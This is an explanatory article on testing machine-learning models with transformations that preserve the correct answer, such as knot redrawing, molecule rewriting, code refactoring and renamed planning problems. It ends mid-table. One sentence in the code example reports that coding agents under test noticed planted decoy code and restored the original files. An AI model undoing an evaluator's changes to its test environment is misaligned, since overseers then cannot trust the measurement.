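# Out-of-distribution evaluation by structure-preserving augmentation

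## What the method is and the ideas it rests on

Out-of-distribution evaluation by structure-preserving augmentation tests whether a machine-learning model has learned the property it should detect or something else that usually accompanies that property. The tester takes inputs with known answers, changes them in ways that cannot alter those answers but make the inputs look quite unlike the model's training data, and runs the model again. If the model's answers change, something other than the property was influencing them.

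### A knot and its drawings

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop of string. Mathematicians represent it with a knot diagram, a drawing of the loop's shadow that marks which strand lies on top at each crossing, where the string passes over itself. The same knot has infinitely many diagrams, because turning the loop or pushing one strand across another can move, add or remove crossings without cutting the string. The trefoil, the simplest loop that is actually knotted, can be drawn with 3 crossings, but also with 5 or 20, as Liu and Liu (2026) explain in *The Gordian Knot for VLMs*, which presents a set of knot problems for models that read both images and text.

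The Reidemeister moves are three small changes to a knot diagram. The first adds or removes a kink in a single strand. The second slides one strand over another, or back off it, which adds or removes two crossings. The third slides a strand across a crossing of two others. Kurt Reidemeister proved in 1927 that two diagrams show the same knot if and only if a finite sequence of these moves turns one into the other. The "if" direction is the useful one for a tester, because it guarantees that no sequence of moves, however long, can change the knot.

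Suppose someone trains a classifier to name the knot in a diagram. It must give the same name before and after the moves, and most of the subject's terms follow from that requirement. The *target property* is what the model should detect in an input, here the type of knot. A *nuisance factor* is anything about the input that can change without changing the target property, such as the number of crossings or the size of the drawing. The tester starts with a *source item*, an original test input (say, the three-crossing trefoil), and applies a *property-preserving transformation*, such as a run of a hundred Reidemeister moves, to produce a *variant*. A source item's *equivalence class* contains all the inputs that such transformations can produce from it. For a knot this class is infinite, so testers sample from it. Liu and Liu used random walks of 80 to 160 moves to make about 440 images for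 each of 1,951 knots.

A *shortcut* is a nuisance factor that correlates with the right answer in the training data, so a model can use it in place of the target property. *Shortcut learning in geometric knot classification* (Mihajlovic and Michieletto, 2026) gives a toy example in which a model must distinguish unknotted rings from trefoils, and every ring in the training data is smaller than every trefoil. A model that measures only size classifies all the training data correctly but mistakes a large ring for a trefoil. Size cannot measure knottedness, because a loop can be enlarged without changing its knot type. Mihajlovic and Michieletto also found real knot classifiers that rely on subtler geometric quantities, which can likewise change while the knot type stays the same. They add that a shortcut depends on both the model and the dataset, so the same network may use one after training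 on one collection of knots but not another.

The large ring is *out-of-distribution*, which means unlike the training data in some stated respect. In *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) write the probability distribution of training inputs and labels as P_tr(X, Y) and that of test inputs and labels as P_te(X, Y), and they define a distribution shift as any difference between the two. Because that definition is very wide, they insist on restricting the kind and degree of shift. No model can cope with test data that bear no resemblance to its training data, and a single model will struggle to handle even all the reasonable shifts. The sentence "the classifier fails out of distribution" is therefore not very informative unless the shift is specified, for example by adding "on rings larger than any in training".

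### The test in symbols

Write y(x) for the true label of an input x, f(x) for the model's answer and T for a transformation. T preserves the target property when

y(T(x)) = y(x).

The tester runs the model on x and on T(x), then checks whether f(T(x)) = f(x) and whether both outputs equal y(x). The first check is weak on its own, because a classifier that outputs "trefoil" for every diagram passes it under every Reidemeister move.

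Comparing average accuracies can also miss changes in a model's answers. A model could be right on 80 per cent of source items and 80 per cent of their variants, yet give different answers to the two members of as many as 40 per cent of the pairs, because its mistakes fall on different items. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, distinguish two kinds of evaluation. A *shifted* evaluation measures average performance on the transformed examples (T(x), y). A *contrastive* evaluation measures how much the model's outputs disagree within each matched set, which consists of one input and its transformed versions.

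The scheme also covers transformations that change the correct answer predictably, so that y(T(x)) = g(y(x)) for some known function g. For instance, reversing every crossing in a trefoil diagram gives the trefoil's mirror image. If the labels distinguish left-handed from right-handed trefoils, the correct label switches.

### Why accuracy on held-out data does not settle the question

Researchers usually test a model on a random part of the data held out from training. Because held-out data come from the same source as the training data, they contain the same shortcuts. If a shortcut s(x) agrees with the true label y(x) on 99 per cent of inputs from the source, a model that computes only s will score about 99 per cent on held-out data. A larger held-out set would measure that score more precisely, but it would still not show whether the model computes s or y.

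*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: judging by shape, judging by location, or counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three also work well on held-out pictures with the same layout, so testing on those pictures can't show which rule the network learned. When Geirhos and colleagues broke the link between location and category, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned to judge by location.

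The effect is just as easy to create in photographs. In an exercise in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a model learns from a set of images in which the pictures of automobiles have a white square in one corner. It scores 98 per cent on test images with the square and 63 per cent on images without it.

*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) describes accidental shortcuts in a popular collection of real and fake news articles. Published classifiers routinely have F1 scores above 0.98 on this collection. F1 combines the share of fake articles caught with the share of articles flagged as fake that really are fake, and a perfect score is 1. All the real articles come from one news agency and the fake ones from other outlets. Verma trained a classifier on only the subject heading of each article, and it scored 1.000 because the two classes have no subject headings in common.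 DistilBERT, a more capable model that is a small pretrained language model, scored 0.9995 on validation data but 0.69 on articles about other topics, with the balance of real and fake articles held equal. A simple word-counting model scored 0.94 on those same articles.

In these cases the data favor a wrong rule. D'Amour and colleagues showed that held-out accuracy can be uninformative even when the data do not favor a wrong rule, because many different models fit the data equally well. Their simplest example is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the duration of infection D. Early on, the number of cases grows at a rate of β − 1/D, so the early data determine only that difference. Infinitely many pairs of β and D fit those data identically but can predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

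The same thing happened with real genetic data. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure that differed only in which of several closely correlated genetic variants they used. All performed about equally well on held-out British participants. On participants outside that group, their performance varied far more, and their ranking was only weakly correlated with their ranking on the first group (rank correlation 0.135).

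*Geometric Learning of Knot Topology* (Sleiman, Conforto and colleagues, 2023) reported accuracy above 95 per cent in classifying all prime knots (those that do not split into two simpler ones) with up to ten crossings. Here too, we can't tell from the score alone whether the network computes something about the knot or about the typical shape of the simulated strings.

### Changing old inputs or collecting new ones

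An obvious response is to collect test data from another source. Verma tested the news classifiers on LIAR, an independently built set of fact-checked political claims, and they ranked true and false statements barely better than chance. The classifiers therefore do not detect falsehood in general. But LIAR consists of short claims rather than articles, and it also differs from the first collection in style, subject matter and labelling method, so we cannot tell from this result which difference caused the failure.

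Verma's topic test has a related difficulty, which he was able to measure. When the word-counting model was tested on new topics, its F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.81, mostly because of a change in class balance and a badly placed decision threshold. The new topics had a different balance of real and fake articles, and when Verma resampled the test set to restore the old balance, F1 rose to 0.94.

Transformation avoids this sort of confusion because each variant differs from its source item only in what the tester changed. The balance of classes is therefore the same on both sides, and each source item serves as the control for its own variants. Each variant also keeps its source's label, since a trefoil redrawn with a hundred Reidemeister moves is still a trefoil. New data must be labelled, which can be expensive or impossible for distributions far from the original. The tester can also increase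 one nuisance factor gradually, for example from 5 crossings to 10 to 40, and see where the answers begin to go wrong.

Transforming existing data can only test shifts that someone has thought of. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there. Scans from new hospitals exposed the problem. Rotating, blurring and brightening the original scans would have left the token in every one. Painting out the token is an easy and highly targeted test, but someone has to suspect the token first.

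Some shortcuts are also too diffuse to remove with a short list of edits. Verma removed the subject headings, the news agency's name (present in 99.2 per cent of the real articles) and the duplicate documents, then trained again, and F1 fell by only 1.2 points. The model could still identify the source from editorial style, which is spread across the whole vocabulary. New data can therefore reveal a failure that no one expected, while transformed data can be used to test what a failure depends on.

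### Augmentation for testing and augmentation for training

To most engineers, "data augmentation" means adding transformed copies of the training items, with the labels unchanged, so that the model learns to ignore the nuisance factor. Testing can use the same transformations, but the model stays fixed and the transformed items serve only to evaluate it.

Using the same transformations in training and testing spoils the measurement. If the training set already contained knots redrawn by a certain program, test knots redrawn by the same program are no longer out-of-distribution in that respect, and a good score shows mainly that the model has learned to handle the program's drawings. To interpret such a result, readers need to know which transformations were used in training.

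*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) proposes the Rubber Ruler Test for models that predict how well an algorithm will perform on a given problem. The test follows the proper order. The models are trained on untransformed problems, then scored on ordinary test problems and on the same problems with their values transformed by randomly drawn curves. Augmented training comes only afterwards, as a possible remedy if the second score is lower. The paper also points out a subtler leak. If the user picks the version of the model's input features that scores best on the transformed problems, that score may be too high.

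The third use is at prediction time. The method in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) edits an incoming text so that the suspected shortcut takes different values, then combines the model's predictions on the edited copies. This is a fix for a deployed system, and its users still need a separate test to find out whether it works.

### From software testing to language models

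Software testers worked out the logic of the method well before anyone applied it to neural networks. For many programs, nobody knows the correct output, often because the program was written to find it. Testers call this the oracle problem, where an *oracle* is a procedure that decides whether an output is correct. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed checking how outputs relate to one another instead of whether each one is correct.

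A program that squares numbers must give the same result for x and −x, so a tester can run it on 1,273.6 and −1,273.6 and compare the outputs. If they differ, the program is faulty, and the tester can tell this without working out the square. This rule is a *metamorphic relation*, a property that links two or more inputs with their outputs and that any correct program must have. *Metamorphic Testing*, a later review by Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018), defines it as a relation R(x₁, …, xₙ, f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)) with n at least 2. By this definition, sin(−x) = −sin(x) is a metamorphic relation, but "sin(x) lies between −1 and 1" is not, because it concerns one input at a time.

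Such relations are necessary for correctness but not sufficient. A faulty squaring program that returned 7 for every input would satisfy the one above.

The 1998 report gives an example of a relation catching an error that a direct check misses. A program that solves systems of linear equations contains a wrongly initialised variable. For one system of three equations, the program returns the correct solution, and substituting it back into the equations confirms it. When the second and third equations are swapped, which cannot affect the solution, the program reports that no solution exists.

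Researchers have used relations just as simple to find faults in heavily used software. Deleting statements that a program never executes on a given input should not change what the compiled program does on that input. The 2018 review describes how researchers used this relation to find over 100 faults in two C compilers, GCC and LLVM.

Tests of image classifiers have the same form, and the relation is nearly always equality, because a photograph of a car still shows a car after a small change. Geirhos and colleagues list studies in which moving an image by a few pixels, rotating the object or adding a little noise completely changed a network's answer. ImageNet-C, a widely used benchmark, applies 15 kinds of corruption to standard test photographs. These photographs already have labels, which the original software method did not require, so testers can measure accuracy as well as agreement.

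Work on language came later. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, searched the literature up to mid-2024 and found 44 papers that met their criteria, none from before 2018. Together the papers contained 191 distinct relations. In their leading example, GPT-4 was asked whether one sentence follows from another. It answered "neutral" to the original wording and "entailment" to a paraphrase, so at least one answer was wrong, whichever answer was correct for the original. Across about 560,000 tests on three models, the outputs broke the relation being tested 18 per cent of the time on average, though many of these violations were false alarms. No theorem guarantees that a paraphrase preserves meaning in the way that one guarantees that a Reidemeister move preserves the knot.

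Work of this kind has multiplied since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews 93 studies. Many of them test language models and also use them to propose the relations and write the code that transforms the inputs.

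## Stating the property and choosing transformations that preserve it

A tester begins by writing the target property as a sentence that is true of some inputs and false of others, such as "this diagram shows a trefoil" or "this list of moves takes the blocks from the starting position to the goal". "The model understands knots" does not work because it is a claim about the model, so the tester cannot use it to work out which changes to a diagram are safe.

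The exact wording of the property matters because the same change can preserve one property and destroy another. In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) count a rewrite of a program as safe if it behaves like the original on every possible input, meaning that it returns the same value or raises the same error, has the same effects on the outside world, and halts in the same cases. This definition suits questions about what a program does, but it ignores speed and style. A rewrite that meets it can still change whether a program finishes within a second. In *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025) collected 94 published code transformations, including some from research on disguising who wrote a program, which are no use for testing a model that identifies authors.

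The same goes for text. Zheng and colleagues give the example of changing "The movie is good" to "The movie is excellent", which should not affect the output of a classifier whose only labels are positive, neutral and negative. The same change could well affect the right answer for a model that predicts star ratings.

The tester then lists the nuisance factors. For a knot diagram, these include the number of crossings, the size of the drawing, its angle on the page and the thickness of the line. Some nuisance factors may still be fair evidence for the model to use. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, point out that whether it is reasonable to use a film's genre to predict a review's sentiment depends on the application. A news classifier that recognises the outlet could help someone who wants to filter articles by source, but not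 someone who wants to detect false claims. It is best to decide this before seeing any scores, because afterwards it is easy to excuse a bad score by calling the factor legitimate.

### What guarantees that the property survives

Transformations differ in how sure the tester can be that they are safe.

| What guarantees the property | Example | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem | Redrawing a knot with Reidemeister moves | The drawing program swaps the upper and lower strands at a crossing |
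| A theorem | Relabelling the vertices of a graph | The question still mentions a vertex by its old label |
| A theorem, given the rules of the notation | Writing one molecule as a different text string | The software drops a mark that records the molecule's three-dimensional arrangement |
| A theorem | Renaming the variables in a program | The renaming tool misses one use of a name |
| Recomputing the answer | Putting new numbers into the template of a word problem | The new numbers make the problem impossible, such as giving away nine of four apples |
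| A reversible encoding | Writing the question in a cipher | The model cannot decode the text, so its wrong answer reveals little about the property |
| Human or model judgement | Paraphrasing a question | The paraphrase slightly changes the meaning |

In mathematics, a graph is a set of points called vertices with lines joining some of them. Shuffling the vertex labels doesn't change whether the graph is all in one piece, because that depends only on which vertices the lines join. The answer to "is there a path from vertex 3 to vertex 7?" also stays the same, provided that the tester updates the two labels in the question.

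Chemists often write molecules in SMILES, a notation that turns a molecule into text by walking from atom to atom. Ethanol is CCO if the walk starts at the carbon end and OCC if it starts at the oxygen. Software can pick one standard, or "canonical", string for each molecule, but as *Molecular notation can act as a shortcut in AI benchmark evaluation* (2025) explains, different software packages can pick different ones. A model could therefore learn a package's habits along with the chemistry. *Where to cut, how deep* (2026) uses four rewrites that keep the molecule the same:

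- taking the walk in a random order
- spelling out the alternating single and double bonds in aromatic rings (the Kekulé form)
- writing every hydrogen atom explicitly
- switching to another package's canonical string, if it converts back to the same molecule

Language models have been sensitive to such rewrites. *MolecularIQ* (2026) found that random-order strings, Kekulé strings and arbitrary ring renumbering all consistently lowered accuracy on questions about molecules. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests a possible reason. It asked models to match the atoms in two strings for the same molecule. OpenAI's o3-mini-high scored 52 per cent when both strings were fully random, but 69 per cent when each began at a random atom and then followed the canonical rules. Strings of the second kind share long runs of characters, so a model can match some atoms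 by comparing text, without working out the structure.

For program code, the guarantee can be a formal proof. *A Formalization of the Yul Language and Some Verified Yul Code Transformations* (2025) proves that renaming variables preserves the behaviour of programs in Yul, a small language used in compiling blockchain software. But the proof doesn't guarantee that a particular renaming tool works correctly on a particular language. Hort and colleagues took 39 supposedly behaviour-preserving transformations from four published projects and checked up to 20 transformed C and C++ functions for each. They found that 23 of the 39 changed what the code did. One renaming tool did not handle assembly code embedded in the functions. Another transformation moved a variable's declaration into the first of two loops, so the second loop used a variable that no longer existed. Some of these errors arose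 from constructs that the original developers had apparently not considered.

Judgement is the weakest guarantee, because it rests only on the judge's reading of the text. Whether a change preserves the answer also depends on the task. In Cho and colleagues' catalogue of relations, changing the tense of a sentence should leave the answer alone in sentiment analysis but alter it in question answering. Testers still use paraphrase because no theorem covers factors such as tone or phrasing. A sensible rule is to use the strongest guarantee available for each nuisance factor on the list.

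### The causal account

The causal account supplies a general criterion for safe changes. A tester may vary a factor if intervening on it would not change the label. To intervene on a factor is to set it to a new value while leaving alone everything that it does not itself affect. Write Z for the factor and Y(z) for the label that an item would have if Z were set to z. The tester may vary Z if

Y(z) = Y(z′) for all values z and z′.

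The size of a knot diagram meets this condition, but which strand lies on top at a crossing does not.

Veitch and colleagues define a matching condition for the model. If X(z) is the input as it would have been with Z set to z, the model f is *counterfactually invariant* to Z when f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′. A tester checks this condition by comparing a source item with its variants. Invariance is desirable only if the first condition holds, because if changing Z changes the label, a model that ignores Z must be wrong about at least one of the two inputs.

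Taken literally, the criterion allows any edit when the label comes before the input. A film reviewer, for example, forms an opinion, picks a star rating and then writes the review. Editing the review cannot change the rating the reviewer gave, even if the edit turns "wonderful" into "dreadful". Knots don't have this problem, because the diagram determines the knot. For reviews, the tester should instead ask what a reviewer with the same opinion and rating would have written about a different kind of film, such as a romance rather than a comedy. Changing "Adam Sandler" to "Hugh Grant", an example from Veitch and colleagues, is a rough attempt at this.

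It can also be unclear what counts as intervening on a factor. Another of their examples is a model that predicts how many readers will mark a product review as helpful. Changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" alters one word, but a more enthusiastic reviewer might also write a longer, more detailed review, which readers would find more helpful. The tester has to specify whether the intervention is on the word or on the reviewer's mood.

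Wang, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization with Causal Invariant Transformations*, worked out what knowledge of safe transformations is worth when training a model. They assume that labels arise as

Y = m(g(X), η),

where g(X) is the part of the input that matters, η is random noise independent of g(X), and m is a fixed but unknown rule. The functions g and m and the distribution of the noise must be the same in every setting, but the inputs may be distributed in any way. A transformation T is a *causal invariant transformation* if g(T(x)) = g(x) for every input x.

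Wang and colleagues assume a set of these transformations large enough that a finite chain of them connects any two inputs with the same g. For knots, Reidemeister moves together with bending and stretching the drawing form such a set. Wang and colleagues consider only the models whose outputs do not change under any transformation in the set. From these, they choose the model with the lowest expected error in a single training setting, and they prove that no model has a lower worst-case expected error across all the settings that satisfy the assumptions.

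In one experiment, each handwritten digit had its own colours in the training data but random colours in the test data. Ordinary training reached 13.3 per cent accuracy, the best of five other methods reached 28.1, and the method of Wang and colleagues reached 96.9. Wang and colleagues used the original black-and-white images as the transformed versions, so the tester had in effect specified that colour was irrelevant. On two standard image collections, they used transformations that a neural network had learned from the data, for which there was no guarantee. The gains over the best other method were much smaller, from 85.5 to 88.4 per cent on one collection and from 78.6 to 79.3 on the other.

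The proof assumes that the transformations preserve the property, and it is easy to choose ones that don't. Wang and colleagues offer rotation as a safe change for handwritten digits, but a 6 turned upside down is a 9. They also suggest that moving an adverbial does not change a sentence's meaning, but "Only Ana phoned her brother" means something different from "Ana phoned only her brother."

### Why correlation cannot settle the choice

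A tester cannot find the nuisance factors by checking which features of the data correlate with the label. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, shows why with a toy example. In a collection of short restaurant reviews, such as "the pizza was delicious", 90 per cent of the sentences about pizza are positive and 90 per cent of those about sushi are negative. The food correlates strongly with the sentiment, but it is safe to vary because replacing "pizza" with "sushi" never turns praise into criticism.

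A feature can also affect the label without being correlated with it. Suppose the reviews contain four phrases in equal numbers. "Was delicious" and "wasn't disappointing" are positive, while "was disappointing" and "wasn't delicious" are negative. Half of the sentences with "was" and half of those with "wasn't" are positive, so the choice between these words isn't correlated with the label. But swapping one for the other always reverses the label.

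Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, proved that the problem is general. In their simplest case, a factor Z and a label Y can each be 0 or 1. Suppose that half of the labels are 1 whatever the value of Z. Two quite different worlds could produce these data:

- Half of the items have the label 0 and half have the label 1, and Z has no effect on any of them.
- Half of the items have a label equal to Z, and the other half have the opposite label.

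Both worlds produce the same observed data, but intervening on Z never changes a label in the first and always changes it in the second. Fawkes and Evans show that no set of statistical independences in observed data puts any limit on how often an intervention would change the label.

A model can also rely too heavily on a feature that does matter. In some datasets that ask whether one sentence contradicts another, negation is especially common in the contradictory pairs. A model that answers "contradiction" whenever it sees "not" has learned a bad rule, but deleting "not" often changes the right answer, so the word isn't a nuisance factor. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that such features are more common in language tasks than wholly irrelevant ones. The tester therefore needs to know something about the subject, as Eisenstein also concludes.

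### Planning problems with the names replaced

Even a provably safe transformation can remove something that the model could arguably legitimately use. The best-known case is Blocksworld, a family of planning problems in which a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks. The hand can pick up a block, put it down, stack it on another or unstack it, but it can only move a block that has nothing on top. A conventional planning program needs only a formal description of the conditions each action requires and the effects it has.

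Mystery Blocksworld keeps all the conditions and effects but replaces the names. *AlgoPilot* (2026) gives "attack", "succumb" and "overcome" as examples of the new words, so "pick up block A" might become "attack object A". Translating the names turns any valid plan for one version into a valid plan for the other.

Renaming preserves the logic only if each old name always gets the same new name and no two old names share one. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) proposes a check for program code that would work here too. It takes every pair of places where the original uses the same name for the same thing and counts how many pairs still match after the change. One-to-one renaming preserves all of them. Picking a new name separately at each place can reduce the matches to chance level, which destroys the logic along with the cues.

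Replacing names with random strings only removes information, while replacing them with real words such as "attack" adds misleading information. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) therefore tests "deceptive" and "non-specific" renaming separately.

Early language models failed almost completely on renamed problems, and many researchers concluded that the models were matching familiar patterns and could not plan. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, show that newer models do much better. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight planning domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. For the renamed versions, they replaced all the names of actions, objects and relations with random strings. A separate program checked every plan. The table gives the number of problems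 solved.

| System | All 360 problems, ordinary names | All 360 problems, renamed | 45 Blocksworld problems, ordinary names | 45 Blocksworld problems, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 19 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 28 | 25 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 35 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 34 | 31 |
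| Scorpion Maidu (a conventional planner) | 234 | 234 | 29 | 29 |

After the renaming, the number of problems solved fell by under 6 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest model in the comparison, and by about 41 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Gemini 3 Pro solved more Blocksworld problems than before.

A smaller experiment replaced the names gradually. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gave 40 Blocksworld problems to Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model. It solved 67.5 per cent with the original action and relation names, and 62.5, 47.5, 37.5 and 40.0 per cent with a quarter, half, three quarters and all of them replaced. The overall fall is large, but 40 problems are too few to say much about the individual steps. The model never refused to answer, and the extra failures came from actions that were malformed or not allowed at that point in the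 plan. Some of these failures might therefore be mistakes in copying meaningless names rather than in planning.

There are two ways to read such a gap. The first is that the names are a nuisance factor and the model was using them as a shortcut. The description contains all the rules of the problem, and a conventional planner does equally well with any names, so a model that does worse without the familiar words must have been relying on them.

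On the second reading, the names are legitimate information that people use too. *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025) makes this point about programs, where renaming a variable from "sum" to "uoWIfiQc" does not change the program's behaviour but makes the code harder for people to follow. Similarly, someone who can easily plan how to stack blocks might struggle to plan a series of attacks and succumbings, but we would not conclude that they cannot plan.

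Which reading is right depends on the claim. The drop counts against the claim that a model can plan from a formal description alone, because the names are a nuisance factor for that claim. If the claim is that the model can plan in ordinary circumstances, the drop mainly shows that the renamed task is harder. Testing people on the same renamed problems would show how much harder it is.

The problems that a model still solves are easier to interpret, because the meanings of the words cannot have helped, although the model could have remembered the domain. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning and found that it regularly recognised four of the eight domains, including Blocksworld, despite the random names. But in the four it never recognised, it still solved 134 problems, compared with 141 under the ordinary names. It lost seven overall in the recognised domains too, so recognition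 does not seem to explain its success.

### A worked example: what does this function return?

Suppose a model reads a short Python function and a call to it, then predicts the result. The property sentence is "this call returns x", where x is the correct value. The nuisance factors include variable names, branch order, the kind of loop and any code that never runs.

The tester must decide whether the model may rely on variable names. Names help human readers, but the question is about what Python does, and Python gives the same result whatever the local variables are called. The tester therefore varies the names and will describe any resulting drop in performance as reliance on names, without claiming that the model cannot follow code.

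The following transformations, all adapted from Mahmud and colleagues, are acceptable:

- *Renaming local variables to random strings, one-to-one.* The tester skips functions that look up their own variables by name, for example with Python's `locals()`.
- *Swapping the two branches of an if-else statement and negating the condition.* The whole condition needs brackets first, or the negation may apply to only part of it.
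- *Rewriting a "for" loop as a "while" loop that fetches each item explicitly.* This is safe unless the program has redefined the built-in functions that do the fetching.
- *Inserting a little code that never runs.* The amount should be small. When Mahmud and colleagues planted too many decoys in software projects, the coding agents under test often noticed the tampering and restored the original files.

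The tester rejects these:

- *Swapping the two sides of every addition.* This is harmless for numbers, but "ab" + "cd" and "cd" + "ab" are different strings. Mahmud and colleagues make the swap only where they can establish that the types are safe.
- *Choosing a new name separately each time a variable appears.* The function would no longer compute the same thing, and might not run at all.
- *Giving variables misleading names, such as "largest" for the smallest item.* The result stays the same, but this tests whether false cues can fool the model. It belongs in a separate test with its own score.
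- *Asking a language model to rewrite the function in another style.* This relies on judgement, and the accepted transformations already cover most of the same factors with a stronger guarantee.

Because each accepted transformation preserves the result, any sequence of them does too. The tester can therefore sample from a large equivalence class even for a short function.

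## Generating variants that lie far from the training data

A transformation can preserve the correct label and still make a weak test. Suppose the toy model that tells unknotted rings from trefoils by size classifies anything wider than 2.5 units as a trefoil. If the test rings are between 1 and 2 units wide, like those in training, enlarging them by 10 per cent makes them at most 2.2 units wide, and the model classifies them all correctly. The test exposes the shortcut only if some of the rings are wider than 2.5 units. The tester therefore has to check how far the variants are from the training data, as well as whether they are still rings.

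### Measuring the distance

The number of transformations is a poor measure of distance, because a program can add and remove the same kink fifty times and end with the original diagram. Comparing the distribution of each nuisance factor across the training data, the source items and the variants is a better measure.

Jaretzki (2023), in *Geometric deep learning approach to knot theory*, made 89 shuffled diagrams of each of 2,977 knots, and a second set of 2,977 diagrams with at least 70 crossings each. The first set averaged 34.6 crossings, with a standard deviation of 11.4. The second averaged 91.3, about five of those standard deviations higher. Jaretzki trained a network on diagrams from the first set to predict a knot's volume, which Reidemeister moves do not change. Its average error was 2.04 on held-out diagrams of similar size and 2.69 on the second set.

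How far a text variant lies from the original depends on the measure of distance. *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of variant with the original problems in GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic questions. Problems with only the names and numbers changed tended to be closer to the originals than paraphrases were, as measured by word counts. Paraphrases were closest when the measure was a neural network's numerical summary of the meaning. Problems with a new story were furthest away on both measures. Word counts are the better measure for a tester who suspects that a model relies on familiar wording.

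A more direct check is to train a simple model on the nuisance factor alone, as Verma did with the subject headings of news articles, and score it on the variants. If it still does better than chance, the variants still contain the shortcut.

### Random walks over knot diagrams

Where the equivalence class is too large to list, a program can walk through it by making a series of small changes that each preserve equivalence. For example, KnotBench, a benchmark by Liu and Liu, starts from 1,951 knots whose simplest diagrams have between 3 and 19 crossings, and uses both the original and the mirror image of each. The program runs 128 walks from each form and draws the diagram at the end of each walk. It then discards drawings with merging or crowded strands, which left 858,318 images.

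The walks use a version of Metropolis–Hastings, a standard method for making a random walk visit some states more often than others. At each step, the program proposes a move and then decides at random whether to accept it. It proposes the moves in these proportions:

| Proposed move | Share of proposals | Change in crossings |
|---|---|---|
| Slide a strand across a crossing | 45% | none |
| Push one strand over another | 20% | +2 |
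| Pull two overlapping strands apart | 15% | −2 |
| Add a kink | 10% | +1 |
| Remove a kink | 10% | −1 |

To decide whether to accept a move, the program gives each diagram D an "energy"

E(D) = 0.05c + k + 0.5b,

where c is the number of crossings, k is the number of small loops made by kinks, and b is the number of bigons, which are regions bounded by only two pieces of strand. If the move changes the energy by ΔE, the program accepts it with probability

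min(1, e^(−ΔE)).

The program therefore accepts every move that lowers the energy or leaves it unchanged. A new kink that disturbs no bigons raises the energy by 1.05, so the program accepts it about 35 per cent of the time. Pushing one strand over another usually creates a bigon. If no other small region changes, this raises the energy by 0.6, and the program accepts the move about 55 per cent of the time. A rejected move leaves the diagram unchanged but still counts as a step, so a walk of 80 to 160 steps contains fewer actual moves than steps.

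(Anyone who wants to reproduce the walk should be careful with the worked example that Liu and Liu provide. It gives the three-crossing trefoil an energy of 0.15, but that diagram has three bigons, so its energy by their formula is 1.65.)

Each of these choices affects which diagrams end up in the test. The energy favours diagrams with few kinks and bigons, which are easier to draw legibly. The walks also make small diagrams scarce. Only 14 of the 1,951 knots (0.7 per cent) can be drawn with seven or fewer crossings, and an even smaller share of the images, 0.06 per cent, have so few.

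The program rejects any move that would take a diagram past 30 crossings. A trefoil can therefore gain up to 27 crossings, while a 19-crossing knot can gain only 11. A diagram's number of crossings also still gives some information about which knot it is, because no diagram can have fewer crossings than the simplest diagram of its knot. Flat-histogram sampling, which adjusts a walk until each value of a chosen factor appears about equally often, can reduce such biases.

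There is also a problem with the acceptance rule. Write q(D → D′) for the probability of proposing D′ from D. The full Metropolis–Hastings rule accepts the move with probability

min(1, e^(−ΔE) × q(D′ → D) / q(D → D′)).

The last factor corrects for moves that are easier to propose in one direction than in the other. Liu and Liu's rule leaves it out, although their program proposes some moves more often than the reverse moves. Without it, the walk is not guaranteed to visit diagrams in proportion to e^(−E) in the long run, as it would be under the full rule. Every variant still shows the right knot, but an average score on KnotBench is an average over whatever diagrams this program tends to produce, rather than over a simply defined population of diagrams.

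The knot software Regina computes a canonical signature, a short string that identifies a particular knot diagram up to changes such as relabelling and reflection, according to the manual's *Chapter 7. Knots and Links*. A trefoil drawn with three crossings and one drawn with five have different signatures, so the signature cannot confirm that a walk has preserved the knot. Liu and Liu say that the signature is identical for all diagrams of one knot and certifies the labels, but the labels depend on Reidemeister's theorem and on the program making the moves correctly.

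### How two models did on KnotBench

In KnotBench's basic equivalence task, a model must determine whether two diagrams show the same knot. Liu and Liu tested Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5 on 200 pairs given as images and 200 given as text codes that list which strands meet at each crossing. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Images | Text codes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52.5 | 52.0 |
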